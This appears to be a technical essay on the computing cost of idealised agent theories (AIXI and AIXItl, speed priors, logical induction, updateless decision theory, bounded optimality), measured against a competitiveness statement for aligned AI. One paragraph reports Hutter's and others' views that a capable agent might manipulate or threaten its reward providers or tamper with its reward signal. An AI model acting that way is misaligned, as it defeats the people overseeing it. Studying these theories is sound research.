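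AIXItl therefore competes with agents of every design whose programs are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Along with each action, a program must output an estimate of how much future reward it will earn. AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's weights. It finds these programs in advance by checking whether each string of symbols up to a chosen length is such a proof. At each step, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

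AIXItl runs about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs for *t* steps each, so choosing each action takes on the order of *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. For *l* = 100, the overhead is a factor of about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. If the rival takes one second to choose an action, AIXItl takes nearly 3 trillion times the age of the universe. With a billion computers, each a billion times faster than the rival's, it would still need about 40,000 years. A program of 100 bits has room for only a dozen characters of ordinary text. A program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, which gives an overhead of about 10<sup>2408</sup>.

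These figures leave out the search for proofs, which happens only once but usually takes far more computation than choosing all the actions in any realistic lifetime. A proof about a program normally has to be much longer than the program, and the computation the search needs roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof length.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it ranks programs by the reward they can be proved to earn rather than the reward they actually earn. A neural network could play go better than any human, but if nobody could prove anything useful about it, its guaranteed reward would be zero. A poor player with a proof that it will earn at least 0.01 would then rank above it. Hutter admits that some programs may choose good actions yet take unreasonably long to justify them, though he doubts that the ability to choose well and the ability to justify those choices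 could be completely separate in very capable programs. This limitation is serious for modern neural networks, because their developers judge them by testing and have no such proofs.

He also mentions the difficulty that AIXItl can switch to a different program at every step. In chess, it is usually hard to take over another player's game halfway through. A program with a good long-term strategy might lose control to one with a higher claim and, when it regains control, have to continue from a position it would never have chosen.

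### Charging the hypotheses

Another way to bring time into the theory is to change the weights. Solomonoff induction favours short explanations, however slow they are. A speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives little probability to data that no program can produce efficiently. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a variant and proves that it successfully predicts data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

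This is a more sensible comparator class than all computable predictors, since it leaves out the ones that would take far too long. It also makes the predictor itself computable, though in general only in doubly exponential time. For a sequence of 10 symbols, that could mean 2<sup>1,024</sup> steps, which is more than 10<sup>308</sup>. The predictor needs only exponential time on sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time.

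Filan and colleagues also prove that their speed prior isn't computable in polynomial time. No fixed *c* can work, because a constant multiple of a rival's polynomial time would still be polynomial. The overhead therefore has to grow as the data get longer, whereas the overhead of Levin search stays the same. The speed prior penalizes each explanation of the data for its computing time, but it doesn't count the time the predictor takes to consider them all.

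### Putting AIXI inside its world

Recent work has concentrated on a different shortcoming, that AIXI is not part of its environment. This could matter for cost because, if the agent's computer were part of the environment, the environment could include the cost of the computer's electricity, and a rival could act while the agent was still computing.

The most promising version for this purpose is reflective AIXI, which came out of MIRI's research. It consults a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, so the agent can reason about others as powerful as itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one such oracle is limit computable, so a program could approximate the agent. That is a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. But the paper says the main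 limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still models intelligence with unbounded computing.

The embedded agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has a similar limitation. The universal mixture it relies on, a weighted average over all hypotheses, is only lower semicomputable. This means a program can compute better and better lower bounds on each probability, but nobody can tell when a bound is close enough to use.

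*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from agents that are limited relative to their environment, and treats AIXI as an incomputable framework whose practical approximations are of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence on the Legg–Hutter score. It describes the algorithms that approximate AIXI as still impractical, but takes them as a sign that the score can rise steadily with more computing and data. Small approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW run on real computers but lack AIXI's guarantees. The new versions improve the account of where an agent is, but the best-known figures for *c* are still those from 2002 and 2003.

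### The competitiveness statement, with one word missing

The AIXI family fills in more of the competitiveness statement than its reputation suggests.

| Method | Rivals it covers | What it guarantees | Overhead in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | All computable predictors | At most about *K*(*μ*) bits of extra loss in total | No value exists |
| AIXI | All agents | The highest expected reward by its own weights | No value exists |
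| Levin search | Programs whose answers are easy to check | A correct answer | About 2<sup>*l*</sup> |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | Programs that provably solve a specified problem in a proven time | The same answer | 5, plus a vast search cost |
| AIXItl | Agents within *l* and *t* that can prove their claims | At least as high a proven claim | About 2<sup>*l*</sup> per action, plus a vast search cost |
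| Speed prior | Sources that a program can estimate in polynomial time | Successful prediction | Grows with the data |

The overheads are so large partly because these methods are designed to match a rival nobody has seen, which is the harder reading of "for every". To build AIXItl, a programmer needs only the limits on program length, time and proof length. AIXItl has to try every program because any of them might be the rival. This search doesn't help with the easier task Christiano sets, in which developers already have the rival system and need to turn it into an aligned one.

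Nothing in the guarantees corresponds to "aligned". The reward *R* comes from outside, and every line of the table would also hold for an agent rewarded for making paperclips. Hutter noticed in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent could get more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. He regarded this as a general problem with successful AI rather than one specific to AIXI. He also thought that AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive. Ring and Orseau later concluded the opposite about similar agents. Some have also argued that hostile programs within the universal prior could steer an agent that relies on it.

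If AIXItl accepted only provably aligned programs, its theorem would still put no limit on *ε*. AIXItl already requires each program to come with a certain kind of proof, so a theorist could demand a proof of alignment as well, once someone had defined alignment mathematically. AIXItl's claimed value would then be at least as high as that of any provably aligned program within its limits. But the competitiveness statement requires a match with unaligned rivals, and one of those might be far better than every program AIXItl accepts.

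## What logical induction can say about cost

AIXI needs no time to think, but most reasoners do. Logical induction is a theory of how those reasoners should change their opinions about mathematics as they work things out.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such changes, because it assumes logical omniscience. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is odd, and anyone who is certain of the sum must also be certain of the digit. The usual argument for such rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bettor can be sure of winning just by knowing a mathematical fact that the other person doesn't, so avoiding every such loss would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant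 and colleagues weaken this requirement by considering only bettors who can work out their bets quickly.

### A market in mathematical statements

Every day, the reasoner announces a price for each statement and has to buy or sell shares in it at that price. A share is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might output every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

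A trader is a program that each day produces a rule for turning prices into orders. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* is polynomial in *n*. For example, a trader with a limit of *n*<sup>2</sup> steps can take 100 steps on day 10 and 10,000 on day 100.

Nobody knows what a trader's shares are worth until the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is then a single sentence:

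> No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor. A market that charged 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" forever would fail the criterion. A trader could buy one share a day, and if the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked at most 5 dollars and would gain 50 cents every day from then on.

### Betting on distant digits of pi

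Let statement *n* be "the digit of pi in position 10<sup>*n*</sup> is a 7". Anyone can write down statement 50, but calculating the digit by known methods would take an impossibly long time. Suppose the market always prices a share in each new statement at 15 cents. A trader sells one share, waits for a proof that settles the bet, and then sells a share in the newest statement. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader keeps the 15 cents nine times out of ten and loses 85 cents the other time, for an average profit of 5 cents. Only one bet is open at a time, so the risk stays limited unless the 7s come in long runs. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead.

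The only price that neither trader can exploit is 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of statement *n* on day *n* approaches 10 cents if no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common. Each price later moves to 0 or 1 dollar, once there has been time to compute the digit.

Neither trader knows any of the digits. A trader can even profit without knowing what a statement means. If "it is a 7" costs 10 cents and "it is not a 7" costs 80 cents, buying both costs 90 cents, and one of them will be worth 1 dollar. Each trader can correct one kind of mistake, so prices that no trader can exploit must be free of all those mistakes in the long run.

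### Rivals with a time limit

Logical induction is measured against programs with limited running time, whereas Solomonoff induction is measured against every computable predictor, however slow. To that extent, the logical induction criterion already includes cost. A theorist can also change the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that if traders had only *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, the inductor could be faster but would be "dumber", because it would have to withstand fewer strategies.

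Polynomial time is a rather arbitrary choice, as *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* points out. The post sketches a proof that an ordinary logical inductor can withstand exponential-time traders if we look at its prices only on days 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. By those days, a polynomial-time trader has enough steps to imitate a trader whose time grows exponentially with *n*. The wait between these days quickly becomes enormous, and the tenth is day 2<sup>1,024</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>308</sup>.

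### Ahead of the proofs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a short argument for why a logical inductor should reason well. If an efficient method can find a pattern in mathematics and the inductor's prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money. So the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. People can still prove it for any particular input by running the program. If the program takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> days on input *n*, the proof for input 30 arrives after about a billion days. A trader could buy a share in "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 90 cents on day *n*, wait for the proof, and gain more than 10 cents. If this opportunity came up infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. So from some day onwards,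 the price on day *n* is always at least 90 cents. The same argument works for any other price below 1 dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan often produced results without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably believe the next one before checking it. For anyone interested in cost, the theorem improves on AIXI because it describes how to form opinions about computations that are too large to run. But it puts no limit on how many days may pass before the prices reflect the pattern.

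### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm used to prove that logical inductors exist has three parts. One of them, TradingFirm, lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that doesn't produce a valid trading rule within its time limit makes no trade that day. On day *n*, TradingFirm combines only the first *n* traders into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list.

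The part called Budgeter keeps any trader from losing more than a set amount. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader stays within its budget under every combination of true and false still consistent with the published theorems. With 100 unsettled statements, that can mean checking up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The part called MarketMaker takes the combined trader's rule and finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. The idea is to raise the price of whatever the trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment, as long as small changes in price cause only small changes in the orders. Without that condition, there might be no such prices. For example, if a trader bought the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever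 its price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, the trader would profit at every price.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find the prices, so MarketMaker tries one combination after another. If it priced 100 statements to the nearest cent, there would be more than 10<sup>200</sup> combinations. It also has to be more precise each day, because the combined trader may gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds 1 dollar, so it can't exploit the market. No trader on the list can either, because if one could, the combined trader could too.

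The logical induction algorithm is a complete specification in Yudkowsky's sense, and someone has written a version in Python. But Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and don't give a figure, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices.

### Why it can't be as cheap as the traders

A better search for prices might save a lot of time, but no logical inductor for ordinary arithmetic can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate the day's prices for itself before placing any orders. It could then bet on the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents". At a price of 40 cents, the statement would be true, so the trader would buy a share and gain 60 cents. At 60 cents, the statement would be false, so the trader would sell a share and keep the 60 cents. By waiting for each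 bet to settle before making the next, it could win without limit at little risk.

This trader fails against a real logical inductor because it can't calculate the prices in time. It can only submit a rule that responds smoothly to them, and the price of the statement settles very close to 50 cents. The inductor is safe partly because it has more computing power than any trader that bets against it.

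### How long the guarantees take

The criterion doesn't restrict a logical inductor's prices over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we ruin the prices on day 23, for example by setting them all to zero, it will still be a logical inductor. The same is true of the first trillion days. Someone who uses an inductor for a thousand years can't conclude from the criterion alone that any of its prices during that time will be sensible.

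The algorithm in "Logical Induction" has a somewhat better guarantee, because the proof that it works implies a limit on each trader's winnings. If trader number *k* never risks losing as much as *b* dollars, it can win at most 3·2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars. For trader 40 and a risk of 10 dollars, that is about 3 quadrillion dollars. If the traders are listed in order of program length, trader 40 must be a tiny program. A 30-bit program comes at about number one billion, and the limit on its winnings has more than 300 million digits. The algorithm doesn't consider that trader until about day one billion, which is nearly 3 million years away at one step per day.

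Learning may be slow even with a better list. For example, if statement *n* is about a digit of pi and its proof takes 10<sup>*n*</sup> characters, the deductive process will have settled only 20 of these statements by day 10<sup>20</sup>. A clever trader could spread its money over many small bets or learn from digits easier to calculate, but it would learn very little from these statements.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no general way to calculate how long to wait before trusting a price. Suppose a program could name, for each price below 1 dollar, a deadline after which every provable statement costs more than that price. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price was still too low after one of the deadlines. An unprovable statement would eventually miss a deadline, because its price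 never approaches 1 dollar. But no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable, so no program can name the deadlines. The prices on each day are computable, but the values they approach are only limit computable.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. An inductor that does little work per day might need many more days, so its running time per day is a poor guide to the total computation it needs. In 2016 they left quantifying this trade-off as an open problem.

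*Logical Induction* also lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and proves that its algorithm has the first twelve. The algorithm lacks the fourteenth, running efficiently enough to be usable in practice, and the fifteenth, directing effort towards the statements that matter for a decision. Someone who wants to know about one conjecture has to wait while the algorithm works through everything else. *variations of the garrabrant inductor* suggests concentrating the traders on the chosen statement, and then on other statements in proportion to their influence on it. Its author thinks it would be hard to prove that this saves time, and doesn't know whether it would work in practice.

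The algorithm also lacks the thirteenth property, and faster computers wouldn't change that. A reasoner with this property becomes certain of a true general claim after seeing enough examples of it. No program can both have this property and approach fully consistent beliefs. Theorists therefore had to give up part of the earlier ideal to get any program at all, even an inefficient one.

### Whether practical systems come close enough

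In an online discussion, a sceptic said that ignoring how much computation a decision theory requires is like ignoring drag when building a vehicle. A researcher using logical inductors to study decision theory replied that logical inductors are at least computable. The researcher expected practical systems to come close enough to meeting the logical induction criterion for many of its lessons to carry over, but said this was largely an intuition, and that one could get the same intuition from the theory of programs that learn from one observation at a time. The sceptic was unmoved, because people had built neural networks without using Solomonoff induction.

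Garrabrant and colleagues similarly hope that designers could build reliable systems more easily if they could relate their approximations to an algorithm known to behave well, though they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors with Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which shares its basic idea with some successful methods in machine learning. These methods combine the predictions of several models and give more influence to the ones that have been accurate. As with Q-learning and DQN, a practical system can use the idea even if the proof doesn't apply to it.

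The claim that practical systems come close is hard to assess because the criterion doesn't define closeness and is compatible with any finite record of prices. A testable version would need specific numbers, for instance that no trader with a million steps per day can turn 10 dollars into 1,000 within a year. Researchers could ask a language model for the probabilities of thousands of mathematical statements and check whether simple programs can make money by betting against its answers. If they can, the model isn't close in this sense. Even if they can't, other programs might, and the theorems about logical inductors still wouldn't apply to the model.

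### The competitiveness statement

A trader's winnings differ from its score on a task, but we can relate the two by turning any rival forecaster into a trader. For each statement, the trader subtracts the price in dollars from the rival's probability and buys that many shares, or sells if the result is negative. For example, at a price of 30 cents and a rival probability of 50 per cent, it buys a fifth of a share, gaining 14 cents if the statement is true and losing 6 cents if it is false. If we measure a forecaster's error by the squared difference between its probability and the truth value (1 or 0), the trader's total profit is at least half of the rival's total advantage over the market. An efficient rival therefore can't keep any fixed average lead over a logical inductor forever, as long as proofs arrive quickly enough to keep the number of open bets small.

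In the competitiveness statement, *r* is then the rival's polynomial running time, and the performance loss *ε* can be as small as we like if we wait long enough. But, as with the speed prior, no fixed overhead *c* is possible, because a logical inductor needs more than polynomial time. Much of this computation is needed because the inductor must withstand every efficient trader without knowing which ones it will face, just as AIXItl has to consider every program that might be its rival. MarketMaker's task would be far easier against a single known trader, though it would still have to search for prices.

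Logical induction also has no definition of "aligned". Its criterion applies to beliefs about mathematics, whatever anyone wants to do with them. (A similar test applies to the choices of boundedly rational inductive agents, a later idea.) A developer of aligned AI could use a logical inductor to predict what a program will do before running it, and so could a rival who wants only paperclips. If both used the same inductor, both would need the enormous amount of computation it takes. The inductor would raise *c* only if the aligned system needed it and the rival system could use a method that takes less computation.

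## What updateless decision theory can say about cost

Updateless decision theory is about choosing actions, whereas a logical inductor only forms beliefs. The theory's central idea is that an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it had observed anything.

The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows how updateless decision theory differs from ordinary decision-making. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. *Towards a New Decision Theory* turns the story into a short program in which the agent starts with $100.

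Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this ignores the world in which it landed tails, compares having $0 with having $100, and refuses to pay. An updateless agent compares the two plans as they looked before the toss. Paying would leave it with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing would leave it with $100 either way. It therefore pays, although it knows it will get nothing in return.

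In Dai's 2009 version, the agent picks the best output for the input it has received. In February 2010 he changed the theory so that the agent first picks a policy, a mapping from every possible observation to an action, and then looks up what to do. This matters when the value of an action depends on what the agent would do in other situations. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If each copy chooses separately, they may reason the same way and press the same button, whereas the policy "press left in room 1 and right in room 2" always wins the prize.

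### Searching through every policy

If the agent will observe ten bits, it might see any of 1,024 things. With two possible actions for each, there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> policies, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>. An agent that waits for the observation and then updates has only two actions to compare. With twenty bits, the number of policies would have more than 315,000 digits.

Nearly all of this computation happens before the agent acts. The best policy is a list of 1,024 choices between two actions, which fits in 128 bytes, and looking up a choice takes almost no time. The overhead would therefore be astronomical for producing the system but could be below 1 for running it.

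The search is often unnecessary. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn containing five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red. There are 671 histories after which it may have to make a prediction. Even if it can predict only in steps of 10 percentage points, there are more than 10<sup>698</sup> policies. Dai says that the agent could try many random policies and would probably find a good one. But it could also deduce that it should divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, as an agent that updates would do. This rule works because each prediction affects only its own score.

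No shortcut of this kind works for every problem, because a predictor can reward any combination of choices. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on adapting the theory to agents with limited computing, describes an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes all the others. It resembles a combination lock with 1,024 switches. Unless the agent can deduce the right combination, it must try half of the possible combinations on average.

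The agent also needs to know what each policy would lead to. For ten yes-or-no observations, fully describing such an environment could take about 2<sup>1,035</sup> numbers. Diffractor complains that the theory's problem description includes all this information from the start, with no account of where it comes from. A real agent would have to use resources to collect it.

### Predicting the consequences of a policy

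Even with a full description, working out the consequences of one policy can be hard. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to read the predictor's code and judge whether the prediction will match what the agent would do. It can't always find out by running the code, because if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the simulated agent will run the predictor too, and so on without end.

One option is to search for a proof that a given policy leads to a given result. This search is slow, and it also has a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If an agent proves that it will refuse to pay, it can also prove that paying would earn it a million dollars, or cost it a million. It needs some other way to reason about actions it won't take, and in 2015 there was still no satisfactory theory for this.

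The agent could instead estimate the consequences, for example with a logical inductor. It can then act without a proof, but its estimates depend on how long the inductor has been running.

### How thinking can hurt

Suppose the predictor uses the 87,653rd digit of pi instead of a coin. He asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even he pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so it plans to pay and expects to end with $5,050 on average. A computer can calculate this digit very quickly. An agent that does so before choosing its policy will refuse whenever the digit is odd, so the predictor won't reward it when the digit is even. For someone who doesn't know the digit, the calculation has reduced the amount the agent can be expected to end with to $100.

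This is unusual, because an agent normally loses nothing by thinking first if thinking is free. Suppose one of two boxes contains $10 and an hour's thought will reveal which. Choosing now yields $5 on average, and choosing after the hour yields $10. Diffractor gives a general argument of this kind for logical inductors, but notes an exception. A simple opponent may be able to respond to a commitment the agent makes now, but unable to predict what a more sophisticated future version of the agent will do. In that case, the agent can do better by committing early.

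Scott Garrabrant, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explains why it is harder to plan for mathematical discoveries than for ordinary observations. An agent can write down in advance what to do if a coin lands heads, and its future self only has to follow the instruction. But the future self will know more mathematics, and the present agent is too small to store a response to everything its future self might discover. It has to choose a complicated program instead of a simple list, and hand control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI more capable than they are.

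The agent also learns things while choosing a policy. To compare two policies, it has to calculate how well each would do, and neither policy was based on the results. The agent could plan for these results too, but if they amount to ten bits, a table of 1,024 entries grows to more than a million, and comparing these larger tables requires further calculations.

### No price for thinking and no rule for stopping

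A limited agent that knows too little can't work out what any policy would achieve, so it has to decide how much to compute before it commits to one. This question doesn't arise in the pure theory, where the agent finds the best policy despite choosing in maximal ignorance.

Dai's theory can represent the cost of computing, but that cost has no effect on the agent's choice. The agent has preferences about how certain programs run, including one that represents the physical world, so its designers could make it prefer a lower electricity bill. But it chooses only an output, by comparing what would follow from each answer its program could return. It doesn't consider returning the same answer with less computation, and it has already used the electricity by the time it has compared the answers.

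A designer could add a rule, such as to keep thinking as long as the next hour is worth more than it costs. If an hour costs $3 and should improve the decision by $5, the agent continues. But estimating the improvement also takes thought, so the designer needs another rule for how long to spend on the estimate. The first rule also has to recognise knowledge that would make the agent worse off, such as the digit of pi. Since a predictor can respond to the agent's choice of when to stop, an updateless agent should make that choice from an even earlier state of knowledge, when it is less able to judge.

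### Versions for limited agents

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) proposes running a logical inductor for a short time and using its beliefs to choose a policy. The policy specifies how the agent will use what the inductor learns in a longer run. Suppose the short run takes a thousand steps and the longer one a million. After a thousand steps, the inductor still doesn't know the digit of pi, so the agent adopts a policy of paying if the digit is odd. The longer run then shows that the digit is odd, and the agent pays. Demski shows that this method solves several problems that seem to need a fully updateless agent, but he doesn't expect it to provide the insight that a real solution would.

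Unlike Dai's theory, the method includes an amount of computing, but nobody has a principled way to set it. If the short run is too short, the inductor's beliefs may be nonsense, because the logical induction criterion doesn't restrict them over any finite period. If it is too long, the agent learns the digit. Richard Ngo suggested using an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one. For example, a run of about 32 steps could govern the run of a thousand. But someone still has to choose the 32 steps, and the beliefs at that stage are even less reliable.

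An AI could make a serious mistake by ignoring too much or too little of what it knows. One reply to Ngo's suggestion warned that an AI that ignores too much could give up control to beings that, as far as people are concerned, don't exist. If it ignores too little, it could miss opportunities to cooperate.

Diffractor makes the problem smaller by ruling out most environments, mainly by assuming that an action in one situation has a fixed effect on the probabilities in another, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The combination lock violates this assumption, because moving one switch makes no difference unless all the others are right. With ten yes-or-no observations, the assumption reduces the description of the environment from about 2<sup>1,035</sup> numbers to about 4 million. An agent that tracks only how its actions affect its expected reward needs about 2,000. These figures still grow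 exponentially with the number of observations, and for forty observations the 2,000 becomes about 2 trillion. Grouping similar situations together could reduce the growth to polynomial, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do so.

The agent also stops searching for the best policy and looks only for small improvements. In one example, it can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for a reward of 1. If it fights and the monster is prepared, it loses and gets nothing, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability that the agent fights. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.5625. To find it, the agent guesses how often it fights and checks whether fighting slightly more often would help, which is true only if the guess is below a quarter.

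In more complicated problems, this method may settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be much better. Diffractor expects it to do well in practice, as similar methods do when training neural networks, but gives no general limit on how much worse than the best policy the result could be. The algorithm's optimality proof also needs assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong, and attempts to plug in a logical inductor directly failed. The series was planned as ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but its contents page lists only five.

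In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth writes that he believes Demski wants to implement a version of updateless decision theory. He says its developers recognise that the theory is still slightly idealised or incomplete. If Wyeth is right about Demski's plan, the cost of an updateless agent matters more than the cost of AIXI, which Wyeth uses only as a model.

Wyeth also suspects that ordinary agents can often get the same benefits. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, then an agent asked for $100 can't be sure it isn't the simulation. If it is, paying will earn the real agent $10,000, so an agent that cares about the real one's money has a good reason to pay. It has to compare only two actions instead of 2<sup>1,024</sup> policies. But this doesn't help if the predictor works some other way, such as by analysing the agent's code without running it.

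### Whether a decision theory owes an account of cost

Someone could answer that a decision theory only has to define a good decision, and that finding one with limited computation is a separate problem. A comment on Dai's post proposes a standard of this kind, in which the agent should return whatever its creator would have put in a table of the best output for every possible input, given enough time and computing power to write it. Like Shannon's perfect chess program, the table gives engineers something to approximate even though nobody can write it.

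This is a good defence when the agent is uncertain only about events like coin tosses, but not when it is uncertain about mathematics. A creator with unlimited computing power would already know the digit of pi, and if it was odd, would write a table in which the agent refuses. To get a table in which the agent pays, we have to specify how much mathematics the creator had worked out before writing it. The amount of computing is then part of the definition of a good decision, so theorists can't leave it entirely to engineers.

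### The competitiveness statement

In an updateless version of the competitiveness statement, the score *s* would be a policy's expected value according to the agent's prior, its beliefs before any observation. An ideal updateless agent has the highest possible score by definition, so its performance loss *ε* is zero against every rival. But a developer cares about results in the actual world. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd and the predictor plays the same game a thousand times, the updateless agent loses $100,000 while a rival that calculates the digit loses nothing. The updateless agent still has the higher score, because its prior includes what it would have gained had the digit been even.

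The theory also doesn't specify a comparator class with costs. It compares policies, and a policy has no running time, because a fast program and a slow one can follow the same policy. To write the competitiveness statement, a theorist would have to choose a set of rival programs, a measure of their cost *r*, and a prior for scoring them all, and decide how much mathematics that prior assumes.

"Aligned" would also need a definition. Dai's agent acts on preferences about how programs run, and he describes translating people's preferences into that form as a major open problem. If someone solved it, an aligned agent could be defined as one that acts on the translated preferences.

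Once these choices are made, a theorist could write the statement and, for small problems, even calculate *c*. Suppose the agent observes ten bits and has two actions, and that evaluating a policy takes as much computing as evaluating an action. For a single decision, exhaustive search over policies then takes 2<sup>1,023</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup>, times as much computing as a rival that updates and compares two actions. The methods in *UDT1.01* should need far less computing, but nobody has calculated their *c* or proved a limit on their *ε*.

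## Theories of agents with a resource limit built in

An updateless agent has no principled way to decide when to stop thinking, and AIXI never has to decide because it has unlimited computing power. A fourth group of theorists starts from agents that must act before time runs out, and includes the limit on computing in the definition of acting well. By that definition, an agent that finds the perfect answer a year late has acted badly.

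AI researchers had discussed this idea since the mid-1980s, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gave it a precise form. One example in the paper is tournament chess. Exhaustive search will choose the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and a player whose clock runs out loses. Mathematicians can define a function that always gives a perfect move in time, but no program on an ordinary computer implements it, so it is a poor standard for judging programs.

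Russell and Subramanian therefore compare only the programs that a given machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. That program is bounded optimal for that machine. In general:

A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected score in the given environments.

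The score depends on everything that happens in the environment, so a loss on time counts like any other loss.

### The regress of charging for thought

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an ideal agent should take the time and effort of deliberation into account when maximising expected utility. A chess player with one minute per move would then examine the positions that lead to the best move anyone could find in a minute. But choosing those positions is often harder than choosing the move, because it is hard to know which ones are worth examining before examining them. A second program could make the choice, but it would use up part of the minute, and so would a third program that limits the second. A rule for when an updateless agent should stop thinking leads to the same regress.

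The regress stops if a designer compares whole programs from outside. Suppose one chess program analyzes every plausible move for 50 seconds. Another spends 5 seconds choosing which moves to analyze and 40 seconds analyzing them. The designer has each program play a thousand games and keeps the one with the better results, so the program never has to calculate whether 5 seconds was the right amount. The designer doesn't need to count the 5 seconds separately, because they used up some of the program's time and so already affected its results.

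However, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this approach moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that designing a bounded-optimal agent is generally hard. A developer could never finish trying every 8-megabyte program, for example. The definition accounts for the compute needed to run the agent but leaves open how much is needed to train it.

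### The same score on a faster machine

Because the very best program is so hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker goal, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>:

> *V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

Here *M* is the machine, *kM* is a machine *k* times faster, and *V*\* is a program's lowest score across environments of complexity *n*. The program does at least as well on the faster machine as any other program does on the original one, except perhaps in simple environments. The definition increases the machine's speed rather than the time allowed because, in a world with deadlines, a program can't be given more time.

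This definition is the competitiveness statement except that it omits the word "aligned". The comparator class is every program that runs on *M*, the performance loss *ε* is zero, and the overhead *c* is *k*. The definition puts no upper limit on *k*, but Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless *k* were enormous".

They also show that *k* can be small. Suppose an agent has three ways of making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. If it runs the first method and then the second, it has an answer worth 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and one worth 0.5 after that, for an average of 0.25. No other sequence does better. Starting with the third method, for example, averages only 0.21, because the deadline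 usually comes before that method finishes.

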